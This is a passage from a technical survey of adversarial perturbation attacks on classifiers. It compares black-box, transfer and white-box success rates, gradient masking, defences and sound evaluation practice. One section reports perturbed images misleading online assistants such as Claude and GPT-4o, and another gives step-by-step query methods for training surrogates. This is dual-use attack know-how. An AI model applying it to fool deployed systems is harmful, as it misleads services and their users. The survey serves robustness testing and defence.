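| Average | 69.7% | 66.9% | 28.2% |

On average, UnivIntruder was only about 3 percentage points better than C-GNC with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Its main advantage is that it needs no surrogate trained on the target's data. It did much better on ViT, perhaps partly because the image encoder in this version of CLIP is a ViT. C-GNC with CLIP also did far better on ViT than on any other model family.

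The method also works without CLIP. The average success rate was 65.0% with ImageBind and 51.5% with SigLIP, two other public image–text models. The random transformations mattered far more. Without them, the success rate fell from 77.6% to 2.4% on ResNet and from 63.5% to 6.5% on ViT. The success rate on ResNet also fell, to 20.4%, when the loss only pulled the image towards the chosen label and didn't include the other labels.

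The limit of 32 is more than three times the common limit of 10 for universal perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate was 96.3% at 32, 92.9% at 24 and 71.1% at 16. Ten volunteers with experience in adversarial robustness judged the perturbation invisible in 64.5% of images at a limit of 16, but could mostly see it at 32.

Adversarial training reduced the attack's success considerably. On 13 defended CIFAR-10 models, the perturbation made the models assign the chosen label to between 14.7% and 30.4% of images, even at the larger limit. Renaming the labels to hide their meaning, for example from "truck" to "heavy-duty lorry", helped much less, lowering success rates by less than 5 percentage points.

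#### Online services and later queries

Xu and colleagues also submitted 100 images, perturbed within a limit of 16, to several online services, with "hen" as the chosen label. They report success rates of 80% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% for GPT-4 and 54% for GPT-4o, including answers that mentioned both the original object and a hen. Only 52%, 34% and 16% of the answers, respectively, named a hen alone. Newer models have since replaced all three. For image search, the rates ranged from 53% on Google to 84% on Baidu, but these include results that only resembled a hen or belonged to a similar category.

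A search that uses the target's responses can also start from the perturbation. For a label-only attack on ResNet-50 at a limit of 16, starting from UnivIntruder's perturbation reduced the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the images needed no more than 12. A universal perturbation that fails on a particular image may still bring it close enough to the boundary for a short search to succeed.

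## Comparing black-box results with white-box results

A fair comparison between black-box and white-box attacks uses the same target, images, perturbation limit, success measure and kind of perturbation, and changes only the tester's access to the target. A universal perturbation usually fools the classifier on fewer images than perturbations computed separately for each image. Comparing a black-box universal perturbation with white-box BIM would therefore mix the effect of access with the effect of using one perturbation for all images.

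### Universal perturbations across six networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a universal perturbation with a maximum-norm limit of 10 for each of six ImageNet networks, then tested it on that network and the other five. Each row of the table is the network they used to compute the perturbation, and each column is a target network.

| Computed on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
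|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 84.0% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 45.5% | 78.9% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 48.4% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

A fair comparison of white-box and black-box results stays within one column, where the target is the same. The value on the diagonal is the white-box result, and the other five are black-box results. For example, VGG-F's own perturbation fools VGG-F on 93.7% of images and VGG-19's perturbation fools it on 64.0%, so lack of access lowers the fooling rate by about 30 points. Comparing along a row would understate this loss, because the target changes too. VGG-19's perturbation fools VGG-19 itself on 77.8%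 of images, which is only about 14 points above its result on VGG-F.

The drop in fooling rate from white-box to black-box attacks varies with both the target and the surrogate. A perturbation computed on ResNet-152 fools that network on 84.0% of images, while one computed on VGG-19 fools it on 58.0%, a drop of 26 points. For VGG-16, the drop is 39 points with GoogLeNet as the surrogate (from 78.3% to 39.2%) but only 5 points with VGG-19. Across the six targets, the drop is between 5 and 22 points with the best surrogate and between 31 and 50 with the worst.

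Much of the variation comes from how similar the two networks are, since similar networks tend to respond to the same small changes. VGG-16 and VGG-19 have almost the same design, and so do VGG-F and CaffeNet, which both have eight layers. But similarity can't explain why the fooling rate between two networks depends on which one is the surrogate. VGG-16's perturbation fools GoogLeNet on 56.5% of images, while GoogLeNet's fools VGG-16 on 39.2%. Some networks are better surrogates than others. Even without counting their effect on each other, the perturbations from VGG-16 and VGG-19 average 60% and 58% on the remaining networks, compared with 43% for GoogLeNet's.

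The gaps may underestimate the advantage of white-box access, for two reasons. First, all six networks were trained on ImageNet and the perturbations were computed from ImageNet training images, so the black-box attacker had the target's training data. Second, the 2016 algorithm doesn't take full advantage of white-box access. With access to the networks' parameters, SGA-UAP, the later method in the comparison by Lee and colleagues, fooled VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet on at least 92% of images each.

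### Identifying radio devices

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, varied the attacker's access to the data as well as to the model. The classifiers they attacked are neural networks that identify which wireless device sent a signal. These networks learn to recognise the slight distortions in each device's signal caused by small manufacturing differences between transmitters.

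In one study, researchers recorded ten transmitters that use LoRa, a low-power radio standard, with 36,000 packets (short transmissions) per device. They converted each packet into a spectrogram, which shows how the signal's frequencies change over time, and used the spectrograms to train three target models. These were a convolutional network and two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, which process the signal as a sequence. All three were more than 92% accurate.

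They then computed UAPs under four levels of access:

| Setting | Target's training data | Target's architecture |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Known | Known |
| Grey-box 1 | Unknown | Known |
| Grey-box 2 | Known | Unknown |
| Black-box | Unknown | Unknown |

The attacker sends no queries in any of these settings. When the architecture is unknown, the attacker uses a smaller surrogate. The convolutional surrogate has two fewer convolutional layers than the target, and each recurrent surrogate has a layer of 128 units in place of the target's first layer of 256. When the data are unknown, the attacker uses separate recordings of the same ten devices, so in the main black-box test the attacker still has data very similar to the target's.

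Ma and colleagues measure a perturbation's power relative to the signal's, in decibels. At −30 dB the perturbation has a thousandth of the signal's power, and at −40 dB a ten-thousandth. They define the success rate as the share of packets that the target assigns to the wrong device.

At −30 dB, the black-box perturbation succeeded on 88.2% of packets against the LSTM, close to the highest rate the UAPs reached at any power, about 90%. A strong UAP makes the target assign every packet to one dominant device, so packets that really come from that device are still classified correctly. With ten devices, one packet in ten counts as a failure for the attacker for this reason. Near this ceiling, the black-box and white-box success rates can hardly differ, even if the white-box attack could succeed with much less power. Comparing the power each attack needs to reach a success rate of, say, 60%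 would be more informative.

At −40 dB, white-box PGD succeeded on almost 100% of packets against both recurrent networks, while the white-box UAP succeeded on only about 80% against the LSTM and 60% against the GRU. Both attacks had white-box access, so this difference comes entirely from using one perturbation for all packets. Someone who compared a black-box UAP with white-box PGD would wrongly attribute this difference to the lack of access.

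An attacker who knew the architecture but not the training data did almost as well as one with full access. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two sets of recordings. The result suggests that keeping a training set private offers little protection if an attacker can collect similar data.

They also tested UAPs between different types of network:

| Perturbation computed on | Convolutional target | LSTM target | GRU target |
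|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Smaller convolutional network | 52.3% | 86.1% | 74.5% |
| Smaller LSTM | 78.5% | 90% | 90% |
| Smaller GRU | 86.8% | 90.1% | 90% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that perturbations transfer best between networks of the same type. This held for the two recurrent targets but not for the convolutional target, for which the smaller convolutional network was the worst surrogate and the GRU was the best. Ma and colleagues don't state the perturbations' power in this comparison, so some of the differences may come from unequal power limits.

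The last test was harder for the attacker because the target was trained on ten other devices, of which the attacker had no recordings. The attacker also had to detect each packet before adding the perturbation, which left the start of the packet unchanged. At −18 dB, about 16 times the power of −30 dB, a UAP computed on a GRU caused the convolutional target to misidentify 81.7% of packets, though the paper's conclusion gives 80.5% for the combined test. Random noise of the same power caused it to misidentify about 0.4%. Ma and colleagues added the perturbation in software, directly to the classifier's input, so they did not show that the attack works over the air.

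### Defended targets where the surrogate does better

Full access gave the best result, or practically tied for it, in all of these comparisons. But when the target is defended, an attack through a surrogate can do better than a direct one. Papernot and colleagues found this with digit classifiers they had trained on both clean and FGSM images. They attacked each classifier with FGSM, both with its own gradient and with the gradient of a surrogate trained on the classifier's labels.

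| ε in training | ε in the attack | Success with target's gradient | Success with surrogate's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

After training with ε = 0.15, the surrogate attack was much more successful than the direct attack at both attack limits. After training with ε = 0.3, both attacks failed almost completely at an attack limit of 0.3, but at 0.4 the direct attack was about three times as successful as the surrogate attack.

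An attacker with full access could train the same surrogate, so the best white-box attack in the first row must succeed on at least 38.54% of images. The direct attack reached only 10.12% because FGSM is a weak search method, so that figure is a poor measure of how many errors could be found.

#### How a gradient can mislead

The usual explanation is gradient masking, which hides errors without removing them. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that changing one input value by t changes the target's loss by

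10t³ − 0.1t,

and that t must stay between −0.3 and 0.3. The slope at t = 0 is −0.1, so FGSM lowers the value by 0.3, and the loss falls by 0.24. BIM also sets off in the wrong direction and gets stuck near t = −0.06, where the loss is only 0.004 higher than at the start. Raising the value by 0.3 would have increased the loss by 0.24.

A surrogate trained on the target's labels probably won't reproduce this small dip. If the surrogate's loss simply rises with t, its gradient points toward larger t, and the perturbation works on the target. A random start also helps, because PGD with small steps reaches t = 0.3 from about 40% of starting points.

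*Ensemble Adversarial Training* found a similar result in ImageNet networks. Training on single-step perturbations can lower the loss either by making the network robust or by changing its gradient so that the single-step attack produces weak perturbations. The table gives error rates on 10,000 images, with perturbations limited to 16, for a single-step attack that targets the least likely label.

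| Target | With target's own gradient | With best other network's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Inception v3, trained on single-step attacks | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 38.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained on single-step attacks | 21.4% | 31.0% |

The order is normal for both ordinary networks and reversed for both defended ones. Perturbations computed on the defended Inception v3 were also weaker against other networks. On Inception v4, they caused errors on 31.1% of images, compared with 39.2% for perturbations computed on the ordinary Inception v3. One would expect this if the defended network had learned to produce poor perturbations.

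The problem with the defended network's gradient was its direction, not its size. Its average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network. But the cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so the first gradient hardly indicated where a longer search would go. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient made the single-step attack considerably stronger.

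Papernot and colleagues distinguish robustness to tiny perturbations, which they count as gradient masking, from robustness to larger ones, which they found could stop their black-box attack. The second finding warrants caution because the only direct attack in their table is FGSM, and Mądry and colleagues showed that resistance to FGSM doesn't imply resistance to PGD. The normal order in the last row is therefore weak evidence that the target's gradients were useful, and no evidence that a stronger attack would fail.

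The training method seems to matter more than the limit alone. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM images was again more vulnerable to black-box attacks than to white-box ones, while networks trained on PGD images were more vulnerable to white-box attacks, as is normal.

#### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation hides the gradient in a different way. The developers train one network, then train a second one on the first one's probabilities. During both stages, they divide the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. The second network learns logits about T times as large to compensate for the division, so it is extremely confident when it is run with T = 1 after training.

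With two labels, for example, logits of 10 and 0 give the first label a probability of about 99.995%. Scaling the logits up to 1,000 and 0 doesn't move the boundary between the labels, but a computer then rounds the first label's probability to exactly 1, and the gradient of the loss becomes exactly 0.

Papernot and colleagues trained digit classifiers with defensive distillation at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The classifiers resisted FGSM when it used their own gradients, but FGSM using a surrogate's gradients succeeded at every temperature. The surrogate had learned from the target's labels without distillation, so its gradients were still usable. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that distillation destroys the gradients attacks rely on without reducing the model's errors.

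White-box attacks soon succeeded against distillation too. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) adapted an older attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. At T = 100, distillation had cut the older attack's success rate to 0.45%. That attack used the gradients of the logits and treated all changes in the logits as equally important, even those that had no effect on the probabilities. Distillation made this flaw much worse by raising the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482.

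Carlini and Wagner instead used the gradients of the probabilities, after dividing the logits by T to keep the gradients from vanishing. They also simplified how the attack chose pixels. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed slightly more pixels. They note that the comparison is not entirely fair, since they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but it provides no evidence that distillation made the classifier safer.

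*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced attacks that, according to Wiyatno and colleagues, had a 100% success rate against defensive distillation and also transferred from other networks to distilled ones. The paper recommends testing any new defence with a strong direct attack, and also checking that adversarial examples computed on an undefended model, which that model mislabels with high confidence, fail on the defended one.

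#### Seven of nine defences

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness to white-box attacks but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable. New white-box attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the perturbation limits that the defences' developers had chosen.

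PGD-based adversarial training was one of the two defences that didn't depend on hidden gradients. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8, while several of the broken defences fell to 0%.

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of masked gradients, including black-box attacks that outperform white-box ones and random sampling that finds errors within the perturbation limit where gradient-based attacks find none. Either sign is a reason to fix the white-box attack before reporting its result. Until the white-box attack does at least as well as the surrogate-based one, the higher black-box success rate is the better estimate of the target's weakness.

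### Black-box attacks on current robust models

The comparison is much clearer for networks trained with modern adversarial training. *RobustBlack* tested black-box attacks on ImageNet networks from RobustBench, using 5,000 images and a perturbation limit of 4, and compared the results with those of AutoAttack.

On an ordinary ResNet-50, most of the black-box attacks succeeded on more than 40% of images, and the best, LGV, succeeded on about 90%. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, every attack succeeded on less than 17% of images, and LGV fell to 2.9%. The next table shows results for four defended targets. Square Attack and TREMBA both use queries, but TREMBA searches among patterns learned from surrogates. LGV and the UAP use only a surrogate.

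| Defended target | AutoAttack | Square Attack | TREMBA | LGV | UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.1% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 8.9% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Square Attack was by far the strongest black-box attack, but it found only about a third to two-fifths as many errors as AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes a version of Square Attack, so it could hardly have found fewer errors, but the size of the gap shows that its gradient-based parts add a lot. These targets' gradients are therefore clearly useful to an attacker.

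The UAP column compares a transferred universal perturbation with white-box perturbations for individual images, so it mixes the effect of access with the effect of universality. *RobustBlack* doesn't include white-box UAPs on the same targets. The perturbation limit of 4 is also well below the 10 used in the 2016 experiments. The low rates show that this UAP had little effect on the defended networks, but not how much better a UAP computed with full access would do.

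Larger models were harder for AutoAttack to fool, but size made little difference to black-box attacks. Among Swin and ConvNeXt models, for example, Square Attack's success rate stayed between 8.6% and 8.9%.

#### Defended surrogates

The transfer attacks in the table used ordinary surrogates, which put them at a disadvantage against defended targets. With defended surrogates, success against such targets rose by about 6 percentage points on average. On Swin-L, the success rate of GHOST, which randomly varies the surrogate's connections, rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. That of BASES, which uses the target's responses to adjust the weights of several surrogates, rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, almost half of AutoAttack's rate and higher than Square Attack's. But one of the added surrogates was Swin-B, a smaller version of the target with the same kind of defence, and an attacker might not have such a similar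 model.

The same change made attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 worse by 35 points on average. This agrees with Fenaux and colleagues' results and adds to the evidence that an attacker benefits from knowing how the target was defended, even without access to its parameters.

#### A defence with an ordinary network inside

One target in *RobustBlack* combined a defended network with an ordinary one. AutoAttack succeeded on only 25.5% of images, the lowest rate of any target. Yet several transfer attacks did better on this combination than on networks with plain adversarial training, which AutoAttack beat far more often. This is probably because the ordinary part shared weaknesses with the attackers' ordinary surrogates. Ranking defences by white-box robustness is therefore a useful guide to their black-box robustness, but it can be wrong for an individual defence.

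### What each route requires

This table compares the main ways to obtain a perturbation, using results from the experiments above. "Search on the target" means building a universal perturbation directly from the target's responses.

| | Full access | Search on the target | Surrogate trained on the target's responses | Public surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Architecture and parameters | Labels or probabilities | Labels or probabilities, and a suitable type of network | The task and input format |
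| Data | 500 to 10,000 images for a UAP, or none with data-free methods | As few as 50 images | About 100 images for digits, or generated images | Sample images, or none with data-free methods |
| Queries | None, if the tester has a private copy | About 5,000 for noise patterns, over 10 million for unrestricted ones | 800 for digits, 150,000 for small photographs | None before the first attempt |
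| Computation | Minutes to hours for a UAP | Little beyond the queries | Training a network, often several times, then computing the perturbation | Computing the perturbation |
| Success | 78–94% (UAPs, six networks from the 2016 paper) | 33–77% (diagonal stripes, five networks) | 79–98% (FGSM, online digit classifiers) | 39–74% (UAPs, the same six networks) |
| Certainty before use | High, because the tester can check every perturbed image | Measured on the sample images | Known for the surrogate, and for the target only with more queries | Known for the surrogate only |

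Only the first and last success rates are directly comparable. Attacks using trained surrogates had the highest range of success rates, but they had easy targets and a perturbation limit about eight times that of the UAPs.

The routes also fail in different ways. A search on the target can run out of queries, but the tester always knows how well the current perturbation works. With a public surrogate, the tester may fool the surrogate every time and still not know how well the perturbation will transfer to the target. A perturbation computed on VGG-19 fools VGG-16 almost as often as one computed on VGG-16 itself, while one computed on GoogLeNet fools it about half as often. Sending a few dozen perturbed images to the target is often enough to tell whether transfer is strong or weak.

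### What secret weights protect

Without the target's weights, an attacker cannot compute its gradient or test a perturbation privately. Attacks are therefore less successful, less certain or more laborious, depending on the method. The owner may also notice a search that sends many similar queries, though an attacker who computes the perturbation on a public surrogate does not need to send them.

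The benefit of keeping a model's weights secret depends on the model. For the defended ResNet-50 in *RobustBlack*, white-box AutoAttack succeeded on 44% of images and the best black-box attack on 16%, so hiding the weights prevented about 28 percentage points of additional errors from the attacks tested. For the undefended ResNet-50, LGV succeeded on about 90% of images without the weights, so hiding them could have prevented errors on at most the remaining 10% or so. Secrecy therefore adds little protection to an undefended model when good surrogates are available.

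Keeping the weights secret also leaves the model's errors in place. Better surrogates can reduce the benefit of secrecy without any change to the target, as BASES showed on Swin-L, and a leak of the weights removes it. Robustness from adversarial training doesn't depend on secrecy in this way. An owner who wants to know how robust the model would be after a leak has to give the tester the weights.

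## Checking a claimed black-box result

A black-box success rate depends on how much the tester knew about the target, which isn't always clear from published tests. A tester who never queries the target may still have its training images, its list of labels or a model with a similar architecture.

### Withholding the training data and labels

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, reviewed the tests behind 18 earlier attacks. In nearly all of them, the surrogate and the target had overlapping training data and labels. They argue that such tests overstate how well the attacks would work on an unknown model.

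In their own tests, the attacker had neither the targets' training data nor the full list of 1,000 labels. The targets were three networks trained on ImageNet. To train surrogates, they downloaded about 2 million images from services such as Flickr and Google, then checked the classes they needed by hand, discarding about a quarter of the pictures. They trained surrogates on 2, 14 or 25 classes, and trained another network, called a generator, to turn random noise into perturbations that fool the surrogates. For comparison, they also used ImageNet networks as surrogates, which gave the attacker both the training data and all the labels.

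The table shows how far the targets' accuracy fell on average, in percentage points.

| Surrogates | Own images, 14 classes | Own images, 25 classes | Targets' data and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

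Access to the targets' data and labels increased the loss by 4 to 14 points compared with surrogates trained on 25 classes, and by 11 to 17 points compared with surrogates trained on 14 classes. With only two classes, the three surrogates in the first row caused a loss of 33.6 points.

The attacker still had some help in these tests. The downloaded images matched ImageNet's class names, and the targets (ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2) came from the same families as several of the surrogates. A real outsider might do worse. The last column could also be too high, because Jalwana and colleagues trained the generator on ImageNet validation images in a related experiment and don't say whether they tested the shared-data attacks on different ones. They don't give the perturbation limit either, so these losses can't be compared with results from other papers.

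In the related experiment, ImageNet networks were the surrogates and the classifiers trained on downloaded images were the targets. Accuracy fell by an average of 31 percentage points for two-class targets and 50 for 25-class targets. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that two-class classifiers are inherently more robust, but the number of labels could explain much of the difference. If a perturbation makes a classifier give every image the same label, and all labels are equally common, accuracy falls to 50% with two labels and to 4% with 25.

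### Blending images to train a surrogate

Jalwana and colleagues also extended their framework to testers who can query the target. They looked for ways to produce images close to the target's boundaries, because a surrogate learns most about the boundaries from such images.

The simple way is to mix two photographs, for example 60% of a tank and 40% of a warplane, and ask the target for a label. This produces unnatural pictures and needs many of them. The better method uses a public or home-made network that has had adversarial training. Perturbing an image to change such a network's label tends to add recognisable features of the new class. The tester proceeds as follows:

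1. Take an image that the target labels as, say, an aircraft carrier.
2. Run PGD on the adversarially trained network to push the image towards "trailer truck", with a limit of 15 on the 0–255 scale.
3. Send the result to the target. If its label has changed, try about half the perturbation limit.
4. Keep halving the interval between the largest limit that leaves the label unchanged and the smallest that changes it.
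5. Add the two closest images on either side of the boundary to the surrogate's training set.

Halving an interval of 15 six times narrows it to about 0.23. In a test with two-class surrogates, simple mixing with 100,000 images per class raised the average fooling rate by about 3.5 points over transfer without queries. The second method raised it by 5.1 points with 10,000 images per class.

Jalwana and colleagues describe this as ten times fewer queries, but each search takes about six queries. If the 10,000 includes only the images they kept, one per search, the method used about 60,000 queries per class, and the saving was less than twofold.

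### Comparing with noise

Any perturbation can cause some errors just by degrading the image, so a claimed attack needs a comparison with random noise under the same size limit. For example, the universal perturbation for CaffeNet fooled the network on more than eight times as many images as random noise of the same norm.

Plain noise can be too weak a baseline. At a perturbation limit of 16, it made Inception v3 mislabel about 27% of images, but half of the Perlin patterns that Co and colleagues drew at random reached at least 57.7%. If a new query-based search caused 60% errors on the same network at the same limit, it would beat plain noise by about 33 points but a typical Perlin pattern by only about 2, and the Perlin pattern takes no queries to produce.

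### New images and unrelated targets

A search can overfit a universal perturbation to its sample images, especially if there are few of them. Co and colleagues tuned their noise patterns on as few as 50 images but measured the errors on 5,000. The score on the original 50 would have been a less reliable measure, because the search had picked the pattern that did best on them.

The target should also come from a different family than the surrogate, unless the claim is only about models in the same family. VGG-19's universal perturbation transferred much better to VGG-16 than to ResNet-152, so testing only the first pair would overstate how well it transfers.

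In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) provide a broader comparison of 29 query-based and 30 transfer attacks in a common code base. On ImageNet, they used five surrogates to run the transfer attacks against 14 ordinary and three adversarially trained targets from different families. Each attack's headline result is its average success rate over the targets, so one favourable surrogate-target pair is less likely to decide the ranking. A reader interested in a particular kind of target still needs the results for individual targets.

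### Stricter limits and different surrogates

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, examined a common test of transfer that uses untargeted attacks from one surrogate with a perturbation limit of 16. They used 500 images that every tested model had labelled correctly, so existing errors didn't count as successes. The surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, and the targets were ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. OPS was the strongest of the seven attacks they compared.

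| Test | PGD, average transfer | OPS, average transfer | OPS on the surrogate itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, limit 16 | 6.2% | 71.9% | 99.8% |
| Untargeted, limit 4 | 2.8% | 14.3% | 96.4% |
| Targeted, limit 16 | 0.0% | 11.7% | 100.0% |
| Targeted, limit 4 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 95.0% |

Reducing the perturbation limit from 16 to 4 cut OPS's transfer rate by about four-fifths, although the attack still succeeded against the surrogate on nearly every image. Wang and colleagues conclude that the usual test overstates transfer, because large perturbations can damage the image content that all models rely on.

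The results don't show how much of the 71.9% is due to such damage. PGD used the same limit and fooled the targets on only 6.2% of images, so the size of the perturbation can't be the whole explanation. A smaller limit would also reduce transfer if the models shared real weaknesses. In the earlier linear example, the surrogate's perturbation needed a limit of 0.44 and the target's own needed 0.31, so lowering the limit stops the transfer attack first. It is safest not to infer the transfer rate at one limit from the rate at another, so a report should give rates at several limits.

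The choice of surrogate mattered even more for PGD. When Wang and colleagues replaced the ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained Swin-B, PGD's average transfer rate at a limit of 16 rose from 6.2% to 78.5%. The second average includes an ordinary Swin-B, which has the same architecture as the surrogate, but the rates also rose on ConvNeXt-B (from 8.8% to 68.0%) and ViT-B (from 3.0% to 71.4%). The same targets could therefore look either robust or very weak in a test that uses only one surrogate.

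### Counting every query

An attack that uses surrogates often needs fewer queries than one that doesn't, but this may be due more to the surrogates than to the attack. Suya and colleagues show this with ODS-RGF, which uses the gradients of four surrogates to choose its probes. Its developers had compared it with Square Attack, which uses no surrogates.

Suya and colleagues combined Square Attack with the same four surrogates in a very simple way. They computed perturbations on the surrogates, tried them on the target, and ran Square Attack only on the images for which the perturbations failed.

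| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after transfer | 100% | 117 |

With equal knowledge, the older attack needed less than a tenth of ODS-RGF's queries.

These counts apply only if the tester already has the surrogates. If the tester trains one on the target's responses, the total should include the training queries. A surrogate trained with 150,000 queries, like the one in the diffusion-model experiment on CIFAR-10, adds 150 queries per image to an attack on 1,000 images, which is more than the 117 in the table.

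Queries spent on choosing settings are easy to overlook. Suppose a tester tries 20 settings on the target, each on a separate sample of 100 images, and reports only the best result. The trials take 2,000 queries, and reporting only the best inflates the success rate. If every setting really succeeds half the time, the best of the 20 will on average appear to succeed about 59% of the time. The tester should run the chosen setting once more on new images and report that result.

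### The target's preprocessing

Many services resize or compress an image before classifying it, so the test should include these steps. Kurakin and colleagues found that blur and JPEG compression can destroy most BIM perturbations. An attack tested only on the network alone may therefore fail on the complete service.

Such processing does not guarantee that a classifier is safe. Wang and colleagues ran PGD through both a classifier and a purifier, a defence that tries to remove perturbations before classification. Their purifier used a diffusion model to add noise to the image and then remove it, so they averaged the loss over five random runs at each step. They then tested the resulting perturbations on eight other purifiers, including simple filters, JPEG compression and other diffusion models. At a perturbation limit of 4, the average success rate was 80.4%.

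This result is strong evidence against relying on a secret purifier, but it doesn't show how often an attack on an unknown service would succeed, because the same ordinary ResNet-50 did the classifying in every case and the attacker had its parameters. Between different architectures, plain PGD at the same limit transferred only 2.8% of the time.

### Sampling error

A success rate measured on a sample of images is an estimate. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the rate on all similar images:

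( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of images, and z is 1.96. It assumes that the tester picked the images independently and at random. The table applies it to some invented results.

| Successes | Images | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 100 | 58% | 48% to 67% |
| 580 | 1,000 | 58% | 55% to 61% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
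| 100 | 100 | 100% | 96.3% to 100% |

An attack that succeeds in 58 of 100 trials could still have a true success rate below one half. If a rival attack succeeds on 50 of another 100 images, the 8-point difference is well within sampling error.

Testing both attacks on the same 100 images gives a more sensitive comparison, because only the images on which their results differ matter. If the first attack succeeds on every image the second does and on 8 others, the chance of such a one-sided result between equally good attacks is under 1%. If instead only the first attack succeeds on 12 images and only the second succeeds on 4, the difference is still 8 percentage points, but the chance of a split at least this uneven is about 8%.

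Zheng and colleagues tested whether the choice of images affected their results by repeating attacks on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, each with one image per class. They concluded that such a set was varied enough to give reliable results.

Neither this check nor the Wilson interval accounts for variation between surrogates or between runs of the attack. Fifty thousand test images can be enough to measure one universal perturbation's fooling rate very precisely. But a second perturbation, made with the same method and a different random start, may have a higher or lower rate, so a claim about the method needs several runs.

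### Why a failed attack doesn't prove robustness

A failed black-box attack shows only that one search didn't find an error. In Wang and colleagues' last experiment with different surrogates, PGD failed on 93.8% of images when the surrogate was the ordinary ResNet-50, but fooled the targets on most images with another surrogate.

The tester may also have stopped too early. Suya and colleagues found that targeted attacks often improved when run for more than the usual 40 steps. The success rate of one attack, which combined momentum with random resizing, rose from below 20% to nearly 80%. Plain PGD levelled off after 10 to 20 steps in Liu and colleagues' untargeted tests, so the best number of steps depends on the attack.

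Progress on the surrogate is a poor guide to when to stop an attack. In experiments by Suya and colleagues, success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising. But against an adversarially trained Inception v3, success on the target peaked after about ten steps, even though the loss on the surrogates was still increasing. They recommend comparing attacks by running time instead of the number of steps, since a faster attack can take more steps in the same time.

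They also recommend harder tests, such as targeted attacks, lower limits and adversarially trained targets. Attacks that all succeed nearly 100% of the time on an easy target can differ by about 30 percentage points on a harder one. A defence's resistance to a weak attack is therefore little evidence that it would resist a strong one.

The upper bound of 3.7% for 0 successes in 100 trials applies only to the attack that the tester ran. Ruling out every perturbation within a limit requires a mathematical proof, which certified defences can provide for some models and images. Randomised smoothing, for example, combines the classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of an image, but this makes classification slower and can reduce accuracy on clean images. Without such a proof, the tester should also run a white-box attack on the defence and check for gradient masking.

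### Estimating the risk from unknown surrogates

A model's owner can't test every surrogate that an attacker might use. Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* that the inputs that fool a model form large regions in a high-dimensional space, and that mapping where these regions overlap for all possible surrogates would take far too much computation.

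They propose testing a small, varied set of surrogates instead. They choose the surrogates with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks represent the same images. For each network, CKA calculates how similar the activations are for every pair of images. It then compares the two resulting tables and gives a score from 0 to 1.

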